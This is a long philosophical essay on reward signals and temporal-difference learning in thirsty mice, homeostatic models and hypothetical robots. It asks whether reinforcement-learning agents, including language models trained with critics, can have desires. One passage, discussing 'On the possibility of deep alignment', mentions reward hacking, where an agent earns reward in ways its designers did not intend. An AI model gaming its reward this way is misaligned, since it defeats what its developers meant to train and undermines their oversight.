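When an animal loses water, its blood becomes more concentrated. The subfornical organ, a small forebrain structure, lacks the barrier that separates most of the brain from the blood, so neurons there can sense the change. According to the review *Striatal Dopamine Signals and Reward Learning*, stimulating some of these neurons makes a mouse drink immediately. Mice also learn to do things that end the stimulation, which suggests it is unpleasant.

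In *Dopamine subsystems that track internal states*, Grove, Gray and colleagues (2022) deprived mice of water overnight, let them drink for five minutes, and recorded single dopamine neurons in the midbrain. While the mice licked, 22% of the neurons became more active. A second wave of activity, involving 39% of the neurons, began about ten minutes after the first lick, when the bottle was gone and the water was reaching the blood. A salty drink that dehydrates mice produced the first response but not the second. Water pumped straight into the stomach also produced a delayed response, which lasted about half an hour and was smaller in mice that had not been deprived of water.

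The delayed response tracked the concentration of the blood. Injections of water activated many dopamine neurons, and injections of strong salt solution inhibited many. Drugs that lowered blood volume or blood pressure had much smaller effects.

The signal reaches the dopamine neurons through the lateral hypothalamus, a region involved in eating and drinking. Some neurons there become active as the body rehydrates, and they inhibit midbrain cells that otherwise inhibit the dopamine neurons. When the researchers silenced these hypothalamic neurons, water in the stomach no longer activated the dopamine neurons. By contrast, activating thirst neurons in the subfornical organ made sated mice drink voraciously but barely changed their dopamine activity until they received water. The dopamine response to the water was then larger than usual. Thirst therefore seems to control how strongly the dopamine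 system responds to water. *Need-selective gating of dopamine neuron cue responses by real and virtual hunger* extends the finding to hunger and cues for food.

The team also tested whether mice learn from the delayed response. Each lick of one flavoured drink triggered a pump that put the same volume of water into the mouse's stomach, and each lick of another flavour triggered a dose of salt solution. After three training sessions, the mice strongly preferred the flavour that came with water. In a second version, the mice had only ten minutes with each drink, and the researchers silenced the mice's dopamine neurons after taking the drink away. These mice formed no preference, so the late dopamine activity was necessary for learning.

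This late activity may be closer to *r* than to δ. A mouse that has just drunk water could expect to be rehydrated, while a mouse given water through a stomach tube could not, so a prediction error should be smaller after drinking. The two responses were about the same size. But mice may be unable to predict an effect ten minutes ahead, in which case rehydration would surprise them either way.

### The same drop, early and late

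In *Dopamine dynamics in nucleus accumbens across reward-based learning*, Huang, Crochet and colleagues (2024) trained thirsty mice to lick a spout when one of their whiskers moved. Each correct response earned a drop of about 5 microlitres of water. The dopamine response to the drop, in units of the signal's usual variation, averaged 7.30 over the first 15 rewarded trials of a session and 0.49 over the last 15.

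The mice had drunk a lot of water by then, but they might also have come to expect it more, which would shrink the error without changing the reward. In another version of the task, the researchers withheld the water on about half of the successful trials, which helps separate these explanations.

| Average dopamine response | Water arrives | Water withheld | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 15 trials of each kind | 3.56 | −2.1 | 5.66 |
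| Last 15 trials of each kind | 2.05 | −0.98 | 3.03 |

The same drop of water became less rewarding to the mice as the session went on. In a temporal-difference agent, the error when a reward arrives minus the error when it is missing equals the reward, *r*. The matching difference in the mice's dopamine responses fell by nearly half. The dips after missing water also became shallower, whereas they should have deepened if the mice had only come to expect more.

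### Reward as a step towards a set point

Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, proposed a formula for this dependence on need. They describe the body's condition as a list of quantities, H = (h₁, h₂, …), such as temperature and blood sugar. Each quantity has an ideal level, or set point, h*. The animal's *drive* is its distance from the set points:

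D(H) = (Σᵢ |hᵢ* − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m)

The numbers n and m control how steeply drive rises as the body moves away from its set points. If an outcome changes the body's condition by K, the reward is the resulting reduction in drive:

r = D(H) − D(H + K)

The table shows the reward for one unit of water with n = 4 and m = 2. For an animal whose only need is water, the drive is then the square of its water deficit.

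| Water deficit before drinking | Reward if not hungry | Reward if food deficit is 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 2.88 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.06 |
| 0 | −1 | −0.06 |

A drink becomes less rewarding as thirst falls, and punishing once the animal has had enough. Hunger also makes water less rewarding. Keramati and Gutkin cite evidence that needs compete in this way, such as hunger inhibiting sexual behaviour. But they get these effects by requiring n > m > 1 in their formula, so it accommodates the evidence more than it predicts it. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* applies the same theory to dopamine responses to salt.

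The formula also gives animals a reason to discount the future. Suppose an animal can remove a water deficit of 3 either now or ten steps from now, and the deficit doesn't change in the meantime. The total reward is 9 in both cases, so without discounting the animal has no reason to hurry. With γ = 0.9, the later drink is worth about 3.1. Keramati and Gutkin prove that, with discounting, any behaviour that maximises total reward also minimises the total distance from the set points over time, so in their model seeking reward and keeping the body stable are the same task.

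### Taste as an early estimate

Water takes minutes to reach the blood, but dopamine neurons respond as soon as an animal drinks. Keramati and Gutkin therefore suppose that taste and other sensations in the mouth supply an estimate of K, and that the brain calculates reward from this estimate. They support this with an experiment in which thirsty animals pecked a key for water. Animals that received the water in the mouth learned to peck a new key, whereas animals that received it directly in the stomach did not. The theory also explains why animals like saccharin, which tastes as if it will meet a need but contains no calories.

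In the model, only water that reaches the body reduces thirst, but newer evidence complicates this. In *A learned oral signal drives long-lasting thirst satiation*, Liu, Namkung and colleagues (2026) had animals drink without absorbing the water. Their thirst neurons still became less active, in proportion to how much the animals drank, and stayed that way for tens of minutes. The effect faded when the animals repeatedly drank without rehydrating, so it was a learned prediction. The brain therefore seems to estimate future hydration as well as the value of the drink. Rehydration and the pleasure of drinking may still be separate, as the biologist Yuki Oka argues in The Scientist's *Why Does Drinking Water Feel So Rewarding When One Is Parched?*.

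Grove's mice show that experience can also correct an estimate based on taste. Peter Dayan offers an account of how this might work. Dayan (2022), in *“Liking” as an early and editable draft of long-run affective value*, proposes that liking a taste is a provisional estimate of what the food will be worth after digestion. The estimate, φ, enters the error as a change from one state to the next (with no discounting):

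δ = r + [φ(s′) − φ(s)] + V(s′) − V(s)

A sweet taste raises φ, which immediately produces a positive error. After digestion, φ falls back to 0. If the food was as nourishing as it tasted, the reward from digestion exactly offsets the fall. If the food was less nourishing, the fall produces a negative error. Dayan compares liking to a loan that later evidence has to repay.

Dayan simulated three foods. In the simplified version used here, an animal sees, tastes and digests each food in successive steps, with a learning rate of 0.5. The table gives the learned value of the sight of each food.

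| Times eaten | Sweet, no nourishment (φ = 2, r = 0) | Not sweet, nourishing (φ = 0, r = 2) | Both in moderation (φ = 1, r = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.88 |
| 5 | 0.31 | 1.63 | 0.97 |
| Eventually | 0 | 2 | 1 |

The sweet food is the most attractive at first but loses all its value to the animal in the end. The estimate therefore speeds up learning without changing what the animal ends up valuing.

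No one had run this experiment with real animals when Dayan wrote. The account also requires a lot of memory, because an animal would have to keep each estimate active until digestion was over and remember which food it belonged to. Dayan cites evidence that when animals eat nourishing and empty pellets less than two minutes apart, they often attribute the nourishment to the wrong one.

Dayan also considers the more radical possibility that animals have no separate reward. Evolution might have given them only an estimate of something like expected lifetime, and changes in that estimate would replace *r*. In the table, however, learning eventually cancels an estimate that no reward supports. Discounting could prevent this, as it does in Keramati and Gutkin's proof, where reward is also just a change in a quantity.

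### What a programmer supplies

In an ordinary artificial agent, the corresponding path is much shorter. In the pole-balancing task, the simulator stores the position of the cart and the angle of the pole. After each step, a function written by the programmer checks these numbers and returns a reward, perhaps 0 while the pole is up and −1 when it falls. The learning program then uses that reward to compute the error.

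*Where does value come from?* (Juechems and Summerfield, 2019) gives the example of an agent that plays the video game Ms. Pac-Man. A human player has to see the score on the screen and care about it, while the agent receives each change in the score directly, through an input reserved for reward.

Such an agent can be rewarded for something it cannot detect. For example, an agent might move around a grid and receive only its own position as input. The programmer's function gives a reward of 1 when the agent enters a certain square while a hidden switch in the simulator is on, which is half the time. The critic learns to predict a reward of 0.5, so the error is 0.5 when the switch is on and −0.5 when it is off. The agent learns to visit the square, but nothing in it represents the switch. In the pole-balancing task, by contrast, the agent normally receives the pole's angle as an input, so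 it has information about what the function rewards.

Singh, Lewis and colleagues point out in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* that the source and meaning of a reward make no difference to reinforcement learning algorithms. They also think the usual diagram, in which reward arrives from the environment, misleads people about animals. They divide an animal's environment into the outside world and an internal environment, which includes every part of the animal other than the learner itself. On this view, a mouse's hypothalamic circuit for thirst is inside the mouse but outside the learner, just as a programmer's reward function is outside an artificial learner.

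### Evolution as a search for good rewards

No one wrote the mouse's reward function. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, treat evolution as a search through possible reward functions for the one that makes a learning animal most successful:

r* = the *r* that maximises E[F(h)]

Here *h* is the agent's whole life history when it learns from *r*, F is its fitness, and E averages over the environments it might be born into. The search finds what is true across all those environments, such as that water is useful, while the agent learns what is true in its own, such as where the water is.

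In their first experiment, agents lived on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. An agent gained 1 point of fitness for every step on which it was not hungry. Drinking added nothing to fitness, but a thirsty agent could not eat. The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions, giving each agent a lifetime of 75,000 steps. The best function gave −0.05 for being hungry and thirsty but only −0.01 for being hungry and not thirsty. This difference was enough to make agents go back and forth between food and water. Every function that outperformed the best fitness-only function penalised thirst. But if relief from thirst was too rewarding, agents drank too much and ate too little.

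In a second experiment, the food was in boxes, and in one condition it appeared only in the second half of the agents' lives. The best reward function made opening boxes rewarding from the start. Agents with that function spent the first half of their lives opening empty boxes, so they already had practice opening them when the food appeared. A reward can therefore be primary even when it contributes to fitness indirectly or much later.

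The researchers still chose the fitness measure and picked the winners. *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action* (2024) comes closer to natural selection. Its simulated agents inherit a reward function from a parent and learn from it during their lives, and their chances of reproducing or dying depend on their age and energy. Researchers don't rank the agents, but they did design their environment.

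### Does nature contain a reward function?

Juechems and Summerfield doubt that the standard picture fits animals. Nothing in a forest awards points for eating an apple, and it isn't obvious that animals have an input for reward separate from their senses. An animal gets only the taste of the apple and has to work out what that taste is worth. Juechems and Summerfield call this problem the "reward paradox".

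Juechems and Summerfield accept that evolution has supplied dedicated mechanisms for basic needs. Grove's findings support this, because the path through the lateral hypothalamus looks much like a dedicated input for rehydration. Cases where value depends on moods or principles are harder. A hamburger is worth less to someone nervous about an exam, and even less to a committed vegetarian. One could call hunger part of the learner's environment, but Juechems and Summerfield find it much less natural to say this of a moral conviction.

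Their answer extends Keramati and Gutkin's formula to goals that people acquire. Someone who decides to become a lawyer has a new set point, and passing an exam is rewarding because it brings them closer to it. In one study they cite, people stocked a virtual zoo with lions and elephants, and their earnings depended on the number of whichever animal they had fewer of. Activity in part of the prefrontal cortex tracked how far each choice corrected the imbalance. But people earned more by keeping the numbers balanced, so the result is weak evidence that they seek balance among their own goals.

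If reward is progress towards a goal, people can't choose their goals on the basis of reward, and Juechems and Summerfield admit that they don't know how people arrive at them. Their paradox is therefore more serious for the ambitions that set humans apart than for basic needs such as thirst.

### How the two paths differ

| | Thirsty mouse | Ordinary actor-critic agent |
|---|---|---|
| What evaluates the outcome? | Evolved circuits in the mouse | A function that a programmer wrote |
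| Does the reward depend on the system's own condition? | Yes | Only if the programmer makes it |
| Must the system detect what earned the reward? | Yes, through the mouth, gut or blood | No |

Evolution shaped the mouse's circuits, but the mouse's own body evaluates each drink at the time, using whatever sensors it has. A programmer's reward function can use any fact in the simulator, and the programmer can replace the function between steps without altering the learner.

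The easiest difference to remove between animals and artificial agents is that an animal's reward depends on its condition. *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* describes artificial agents whose rewards depend on the state of their simulated bodies. In most artificial agents, though, the tenth drop of juice produces the same reward as the first.

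An animal can also detect an outcome without representing it. When Grove's team pumped water into the stomachs of mice, the animals' dopamine neurons responded although the mice had neither seen nor tasted the water. Sensors in their bodies had detected a change in their blood, which does not require the mice to perceive or think of water. But the mice learned which drink to prefer only when a flavour came with the water, and earlier attempts to train animals to work for water delivered straight to the stomach had failed.

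## Is an internal learning signal enough when reward comes from outside?

A programmer's function, not the agent's own body, evaluates what happens to an actor-critic agent. Whether this matters for desire depends partly on how much of the temporal-difference error comes from the agent itself.

### What the agent adds to the reward

The error has one part that the reward function supplies and one that the agent computes from its own estimates:

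δ = r + [γV(s′) − V(s)]

The part in brackets is the change in the critic's estimate. The table shows both parts for the trained juice agent, with γ = 1.

| Moment | Reward, r | Change in estimate, V(s′) − V(s) | δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light comes on | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Light to juice-due moment | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Juice arrives | 1 | −1 | 0 |

When the light appears, the temporal-difference error comes entirely from the agent's own estimates of future reward, and no one programmed the agent to treat the light as a sign of reward.

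But those estimates come from past rewards. The first error at the light, 0.25, was a quarter of the reward from the first juice, because the critic had passed that reward back in two steps, halving it each time. If the programmer's function had given −1 for juice, the error would have been −0.25. A programmer can start the critic with values above zero, but if no reward ever follows, learning gradually lowers them.

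The agent's own part also adds nothing to the total. Over a trial, each estimate enters the sum once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so everything cancels except the value of the starting state, s₀:

Σₜ γᵗ[γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)] = −V(s₀)

This holds if the trial ends in a state worth 0 and the estimates stay fixed during the trial. In the table, the changes in estimated value are 1, 0 and −1, which add up to 0, the value of the waiting period. The temporal-difference error can be positive before the reward arrives, but its total over the trial comes entirely from *r*.

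### Wants that depend on other wants

On the original reward theory, the agent does not want the light for its own sake, because the light stops producing an error once the juice stops coming. At most, it wants the light as a means to juice. If the rule that rewards juice belongs to the programmer and not to the agent, the agent has no intrinsic desire for juice either, and the light would not lead to anything it wants for its own sake.

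Haas defends a rival theory that an organism desires something if processes within it assign the thing reward or expected value. Expected value covers instrumental desires. The trained critic assigns expected value to the light, so the light could still count as something the agent wants. But if the agent wants the light only as a means, we can't tell from this theory alone what it wants the light for.

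Pober warns against equating learned cues with instrumental desires. A cue such as the light is more like an indicator of a standing desire, and people can also come to desire it for its own sake. George Ainslie doubts that all human goals derive from a few innately rewarding events, because the connection is hard to believe for many common pursuits. If Ainslie is right, people differ from a standard agent, in which every learned value depends on the reward *r*.

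A monkey's interest in the light also derives from its desire for juice, but no one concludes that the monkey wants nothing. The agent's learned wants are a problem only if it has nothing that corresponds to that desire.

### Animals did not choose their rewards either

Schroeder's definition of desire requires a creature to have the capacity to represent something and to use that capacity to make the thing a reward. It sets no condition on who designed the reward system. If an outside origin ruled out desire, it would seem to rule it out for animals too, since evolution gave them their basic rewards.

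Sripada's 2026 talk *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility* describes artificial and biological learners in the same terms. A designer or biology has to specify the reward function in advance. That function determines what the agent seeks for its own sake, and the learning it governs cannot change the function. Suppose an agent is rewarded for cheese but not for grapes. It might end up with grapes by accident, or because it doesn't know which path leads to cheese. But if its values are accurate and it makes no mistakes, it will never choose grapes over cheese.

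Sripada argues that experience can't correct a bad reward function the way evidence can correct a bad starting belief. Beliefs correspond to the agent's learned values, which do change. The reward function corresponds to the standard of accuracy for judging beliefs, which evidence does not change. Letting the agent choose among several reward functions doesn't help, because it would need a higher-order reward function to choose by, and that one would be fixed.

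Sripada concludes that no agent of this kind can be truly morally responsible for what it does, and leaves open whether people are such agents. The argument is about responsibility, not desire. But if people can want things for their own sake without having chosen their reward functions, then lack of choice doesn't prevent an artificial agent from doing so either. This comparison answers the objection about where the reward function comes from, but it doesn't show that a programmer's function is connected to the agent the way a mouse's thirst circuit is connected to the mouse.

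Sripada also allows that people acquire new rewards. A child might innately like athletic displays and good company, and get both from watching the Detroit Lions, an American football team, with their father and friends. The team itself then becomes a source of reward signals, through a process Sripada calls attachment. Biology therefore fixes the basis for forming attachments, not a final list of rewards. Sripada suggests that learning about hidden variables, in which a learner infers something it cannot observe directly, gives a rough first account of attachment.

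Attachment would allow a person to acquire an intrinsic desire in Schroeder's sense. If the fan later watches alone and still finds a win rewarding, the reward no longer depends on having company. A standard critic can't make the light rewarding in itself, but a designer could add a similar process. Suppose that after 100 trials with juice, the program permanently gives the light a reward of 0.2. If the juice then stopped coming, the error at the light would fall to 0.2 and stay there, whereas in a standard agent it would fall to 0. The agent would have acquired a new reward, but through a process the designer supplied.

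Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, explains how a system can have goals even if its reward function is part of its environment. On this account, a system is an agent if it learned to act as it does through a process that takes into account how its outputs affect its later inputs. By this standard, Butlin counts the neural network DQN as an agent but not AlexNet. AlexNet learned to label images by receiving the correct label after each attempt, and its answers had no effect on which image came next. DQN learned to play Atari games from changes in the score, so it had to learn moves that earned no points immediately but made later points possible. A network trained to copy all of DQN's moves from examples would play equally well, but Butlin would not count it as an agent, because its training would not have depended on what the moves led to.

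Butlin (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, adds that systems that use a model to search ahead may even act for reasons, in a sense. Neither argument requires the agent to have supplied its own reward. But Schroeder's theory of desire requires a representation of the goal to produce the learning signal, and Butlin's conditions for agency don't. A system could therefore meet Butlin's conditions and still have no desires in Schroeder's sense.

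### Does the system have to be alive?

*On the possibility of deep alignment* (2025) argues that only living agents have motivation of their own, because desire and value depend on cognition being inseparable from the physical processes that carry it out, as it is in living things. The paper therefore predicts that simulated agents will have problems like reward hacking, where an agent earns reward in ways its designers did not intend. This prediction does little to distinguish simulated agents from living ones, because rats will also work hard to stimulate their own brains.

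In the 2026 talk *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience*, Butlin responds to the related claim that only living, self-maintaining systems have the interests needed for good and bad feelings. Animals have such feelings about staying alive, but also about external events, including those connected with reproduction. A non-living system could replicate the internal processes behind these feelings, and if conscious experience depends only on what happens inside a system, it would then have the same feelings.

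The point about reproduction also applies to desire. Animals can want to mate or protect their young even at some risk to their survival, so a desire need not be for something that helps the animal survive. An opponent could still hold that a creature must maintain itself before it can want anything, including things that don't help it survive.

The last step is harder to apply to desire, because whether a state counts as a desire may depend on how it came about. Butlin's own 2022 account makes agency depend on a system's history, which implies that a perfect replica of an adult human formed by chance in a swamp would not be an agent at first, despite having the same internal processes as a person. A reward theorist could drop the last step and argue that a machine with both the right processes and the right history of learning would have desires. But *On the possibility of deep alignment*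 would still reject the middle step, since a computer cannot copy a process that is inseparable from living matter. The source of the reward doesn't affect that disagreement, which is about what cognition is.

### Can a supplied number represent anything?

A more specific objection follows from the original theory. For Juan to want approval, his own representation of approval has to contribute to the learning signal. An ordinary agent receives only a number as its reward, and a number such as 1 does not in itself represent juice, approval or anything else.

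Nicholas Shea's theory of representation, on which Tan relies, suggests that a supplied number could represent something. On this theory, a system has representations if it reliably brings about some outcome in varied conditions, if a process such as evolution or learning has shaped it to do so, and if it succeeds by exploiting a correlation between an internal state and something in the world. A state F correlates with a condition G if F changes the probability of G:

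P(G | F) ≠ P(G)

The pole-balancing agent seems to meet these conditions. It learns to keep the pole up whichever way the pole starts to tip. Suppose the pole falls on one step in 200, and *r* is −1 when it falls and 0 otherwise. The probability that the pole has just fallen is 0.5% on a randomly chosen step, but 100% on a step where *r* is −1. The agent learns to balance the pole only because of this correlation.

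If a person pressed a button to give the agent −1 whenever the pole fell, *r* would correlate with both the button press and the fall. Tan describes a similar problem about frogs. Certain cells in a frog's eye respond to small dark objects, but this helps the frog eat only because such objects tend to be nutritious insects, so the link with food explains the frog's success. By the same reasoning, the agent learns to balance the pole because *r* tracks falls, so *r* more plausibly represents the fall rather than the button press.

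Tan applies Shea's theory mainly to the error and to the critic's estimates, which on this account represent facts about reward. Extending the theory to *r* weakens the objection that a supplied number represents nothing, and is compatible with Pober's point that received reward can't misrepresent how much reward a creature is getting. If a faulty sensor makes the reward function return −1 while the pole is up, the agent has still received −1, but that number misrepresents whether the pole is up.

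Even so, Schroeder's theory requires slightly more than that *r* represent the fall. Two people can both see that it is raining when only one of them wants rain, so representing rain must be separate from treating it as a reward. The pole-balancing agent also has information about the pole that is separate from *r*, but the programmer's function usually computes *r* without using that information. The agent may therefore represent the pole and receive a reward that tracks the pole, while the connection between the two lies outside the agent.

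### Four versions of one robot

A hypothetical robot can show how much the connection matters. It learns to press a lever for juice, which it uses as fuel. One of its internal states becomes active when its camera detects juice in a cup. Its actor and critic receive this state as an input, and we assume for the sake of argument that the state represents juice. Four versions of the robot differ only in where the reward comes from.

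- The *button robot* gets a reward of 1 when a person watching from the next room sees juice in the cup and presses a button.
- The *scale robot* runs the same rule on its own computer, using a scale under the cup that detects juice by its weight. The actor and critic do not receive the reading.
- The *camera robot* gets a reward of 1 when its own juice state becomes active.
- The *hungry robot* works like the camera robot, but multiplies the reward by how empty its fuel tank is, from 0 when full to 1 when empty.

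Under normal conditions, the button, scale and camera robots receive the same rewards, compute the same errors and learn the same behaviour. They differ only when something goes wrong with the camera, as the table of rewards shows.

| Situation | Button | Scale | Camera | Hungry, tank half empty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Juice in cup, camera working | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Juice in cup, lens covered | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
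| No juice, photograph of juice before the lens | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

The original theory fits the camera robot best. The robot's representation of juice contributes directly to the reward, and the rule connecting them remains in place when there is no juice. A designer wrote that rule, but it is now part of the robot's organisation, much as Juan's desire for approval is part of his brain's organisation.

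The button robot's juice state can still affect the error, because the critic may learn to give it a high value. But the light can affect the error in the same way, and the juice state's influence would fade if the person stopped pressing the button. Suppose the person decides overnight to reward lemonade instead. If the person's habit counted as the robot's desire, the robot would have a new intrinsic desire the next morning although nothing in it had changed. Schroeder could deny that the habit is the robot's desire, as he does for a drug's direct effect on dopamine, because the signal does not come from the creature's own representation of the thing supposedly desired.

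The boundary between agent and environment is conventional, as Haas notes about parts of the body and *Subjective functions* (Gershman, 2025) notes about hunger. Treating the person as part of the robot's reward system therefore cannot by itself give the robot a desire. The combined system would include a desire for the robot to get juice, but that desire might simply be the person's.

The scale robot is a harder case because, although its camera plays no part in producing the reward, its scale could count as another sense, like the sensors that respond to the concentration of a mouse's blood. Pober includes representations of the body's condition among the inputs to received reward. If a mouse's blood sensors produce such representations, the robot could count as representing the weight of the cup's contents. It might then desire that weight in the cup, since an equal weight of water would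 earn the same reward.

On the original theory, the hungry robot probably wants a full tank for its own sake and juice as a means to one, as Schroeder's reasoning about hungry animals implies. Its design resembles Juechems and Summerfield's proposal that animals track their current and desired internal states. Making the reward depend on an internal need changes what the robot wants, but on the original theory the camera robot can have a desire without such a need.

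The revised theory depends less on where the reward comes from, because it identifies desire with expected reward, which all four robots can learn. None of them meets Pober's conditions yet, because a standard critic doesn't link the light to juice in particular and a standard actor doesn't use the critic's estimates. If each robot also learned that the light predicts juice and that juice brings reward, and used these predictions to choose its actions, Pober could count all four as wanting juice. This includes the button robot, which would expect juice to be rewarding even though a person supplies the reward.

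The hungry robot's critic also needs the fuel level as an input to predict that juice will be rewarding only when the robot needs fuel. Suppose the tank is empty on half of the trials and full on the other half. Without the fuel level, the critic will learn a value of 0.5 for the moment when juice is due, whether the tank is empty or full. If it receives the fuel level, it will learn a value of 1 for that moment when the tank is empty and 0 when it is full.

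On Haas's theory, all four robots could have instrumental desires, because their critics assign expected value to the light. The camera robot and the hungry robot also themselves assign reward to juice, as does the scale robot if the scale counts as part of the robot. A person assigns the button robot's rewards, which fits Haas's observation that machine learning researchers use reward to communicate what they want the agent to achieve. On de Font-Reaulx's evidentialist view, the source of the reward matters mainly because it affects how reliable *r* is as evidence of value.

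*On the possibility of deep alignment* would rule out all four. The hungry robot has to refuel or stop working, but its program could run just as well on another machine.

A critic of the original theory could object that the button and camera robots are too alike for only one of them to have a desire. They learn from the same numbers, and a designer could turn one into the other by changing the source of one input. A defender can point to the photograph, which produces a reward for the camera robot but not for the button robot. The camera robot responds to what it takes to be juice, as people respond to what they take to be approval. Still, this difference seems unlikely to persuade anyone who thinks that wanting requires feelings or being alive.

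### When the agent chooses its own goals

Gershman's paper, from December 2025, proposes letting the agent choose what to be rewarded for. The agent picks a state *g* as its goal and receives a reward of 1 in that state and 0 elsewhere. It chooses the goal that it expects to produce the largest sum of discounted temporal-difference errors:

U(g) = E[δ₀ + γδ₁ + γ²δ₂ + …] = T(g) − V(g)

Here T(g) is the discounted reward the agent would collect on average by pursuing the goal, and V(g) is the critic's current estimate of it. The second equality holds because the rewards in the errors add up to T(g) and the changes in the critic's estimates add up to −V(g), as in the juice example.

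The table compares three possible goals for an agent in a house.

| Goal | T | V | U |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearby corner, route well known | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Loft, reachable but hardly practised | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Sealed room, impossible to enter | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The agent chooses the loft. As it practises, its estimate for the loft rises towards 0.7 and U falls towards 0, so the agent looks for something else to learn. An agent that chose goals by their value alone would keep going to the corner. Gershman also describes a version that combines the two measures. With equal weights, the corner scores 0.45 and the loft 0.6, so the agent tries the loft first. Once it has mastered the loft, that score falls to 0.35 and the agent goes back to the corner.

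To use this rule, the agent has to predict its own errors. It can't do this by comparing T(g) with V(g), because V(g) is already its best estimate of T(g). It would need another way to tell which goals it has underestimated. Gershman acknowledges that the framework is not yet fully worked out as a practical algorithm.

Gershman cites an experiment with four- and five-year-olds as evidence that people choose goals in a similar way. When adults asked the children to fetch a pencil from a wall, most took one within easy reach. When the adults invited them to play instead, the children tended to jump for a higher one. This shows that children set themselves goals that differ from those adults give them. The result fits the idea that children look for pleasant surprises, but they may simply have enjoyed jumping.

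If the agent can represent its chosen goal and uses that representation to produce the reward, it resembles the camera robot, and under the original theory it could count as desiring to reach the loft. With U alone, though, the agent would drop each goal once it could reach it reliably, whereas Schultz's monkeys kept working for juice long after they had learned to expect it. The combined version behaves more like the monkeys because a goal keeps some of its appeal after the agent has mastered it.

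Sripada would point out that the designer still supplied the rule for choosing goals, and that the agent cannot use that rule to replace it. The same may be true of a child who jumps for a pencil, if evolution supplied the child's taste for a challenge. Unlike the programmer of an ordinary agent, though, the designer does not choose what the agent will be rewarded for reaching.

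## Is the error present when the agent acts?

The hypothetical robots were still learning, so each reward could change what they did later. Most artificial agents in use have stopped learning. Dopamine neurons signal throughout an animal's life, but a typical agent's temporal-difference error exists only during training, in a program that adjusts the agent. Users never run that program. Proponents of a theory that defines desire by a learning signal have to explain what happens to the agent's desires when training ends.

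### Training a language model with a critic

A language model writes text in small pieces called tokens. When developers train one by reinforcement learning, the state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the policy is the model itself. Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026), in *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, describe a current version of this training. In their maths tasks, the model writes a complete answer and receives a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not. Every earlier token has a reward of 0. A separate critic estimates the chance of success at each token, and the training program computes the usual error, δ, generally with γ at 1. It then trains the actor on a weighted sum of each error and the later errors in the same answer:

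Aₜ = δₜ + λδₜ₊₁ + λ²δₜ₊₂ + …

When λ is 0, this is the simple actor from the juice example. When λ is 1, the intermediate value estimates cancel, and Aₜ is the final reward minus V(sₜ). The table shows a correct answer with only four steps.

| Step | V before the step | δ | A if λ = 0.5 | A if λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.6 | −0.3 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
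| 4 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Step 2 lowered the critic's estimate, but with λ at 1, training still strengthens that step because the answer turned out to be right. Qi and colleagues use a λ close to 1 for long answers, such as 0.9975 for 1,000 tokens.

The training program calculates the temporal-difference error after the model has finished writing. It then uses the error to change the model's weights, the stored numbers that determine how the network responds, which affects only later answers. Developers discard the critic after training, so Qi and colleagues can give it information that the model never receives, such as the correct answer. It would be odd to locate the model's desires in expectations based on facts that the model cannot access.

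These critics can also be poor at tracking the chance of success as an answer develops. Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, measured that chance by having a model finish the same partial answer many times. It often changed sharply from one point to the next while the critic's estimate hardly moved. One cause is that training compares every estimate in an answer with the same final result. For a correct answer, estimates of 0.4 and 0.8 have an average squared error of 0.2, but two estimates of 0.6 average only 0.16, so training favours the flatter pair. The errors computed from such a critic miss many changes in the model's chance of success, whereas a monkey's dopamine neurons respond within a fraction of a second.

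Many developers now train reasoning systems without a critic, or value network, according to *Unlocking the Critic* (2026). The model writes several answers to the same problem, and the program compares each answer's reward with the group's average. If two of four answers are correct, every token in those two gets 0.5 and every token in the others gets −0.5. This difference is a reward prediction error but not a temporal-difference error, because it does not compare successive states. However, *S3AC* (2026) reports using a critic to train a model with 397 billion parameters.

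### Does the network process the reward?

Butlin uses the timing of reward to argue that some networks cannot have good or bad feelings about their inputs. In a feedforward network, information passes once from input to output. The reward arrives only after the network has produced an action, and a training program then changes the weights. The reward comes too late to affect how the network processed that input, so it can't have produced a feeling about the input if such a feeling would have to arise during that pass.

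The argument has less force against Schroeder's theory of desire, because a learning signal can affect behavior later. But the argument also raises the question of what counts as the agent. If the agent is only the network, neither the reward nor the error is one of its states. If it also includes the training program, both are, but then the agent loses that part when training ends.

Butlin also describes systems that the argument does not cover. In algorithm distillation, a network receives a record of past observations, actions and rewards as input. It can link the rewards to what came before them and act differently as a result, so the reward does affect its processing. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, uses a value network during play to evaluate positions that might arise, and becomes more likely to choose moves that lead to good positions. It receives no rewards and learns nothing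 during the game.

AlphaGo meets Pober's requirement that the expectation exist before the action and help to cause it. As with a Q-learning agent, changing AlphaGo's estimates could change its next choice. The expectation also concerns a particular outcome, because the value network estimates the chance of winning. So on the revised theory, AlphaGo is a better candidate for having a desire than a standard actor-critic agent. The answer is less clear on the original theory, because a win no longer contributes to any learning.

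Butlin is more doubtful about the action values of DQN, the Atari-playing network. These values are the final output of the network's evaluation and aren't used in further processing, which makes them more like feelings of motivation than like pleasure or pain. That may disqualify them as feelings of the kind Butlin has in mind, but it doesn't count against calling them desires.

### Switching off the learning signal

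A programmer can freeze the trained juice agent in stages. Each row of the table keeps the changes from the row above.

| Change to the agent | Does juice still contribute to δ? | Does a critic still expect juice? | Does the agent still press the lever? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | Yes | Yes |
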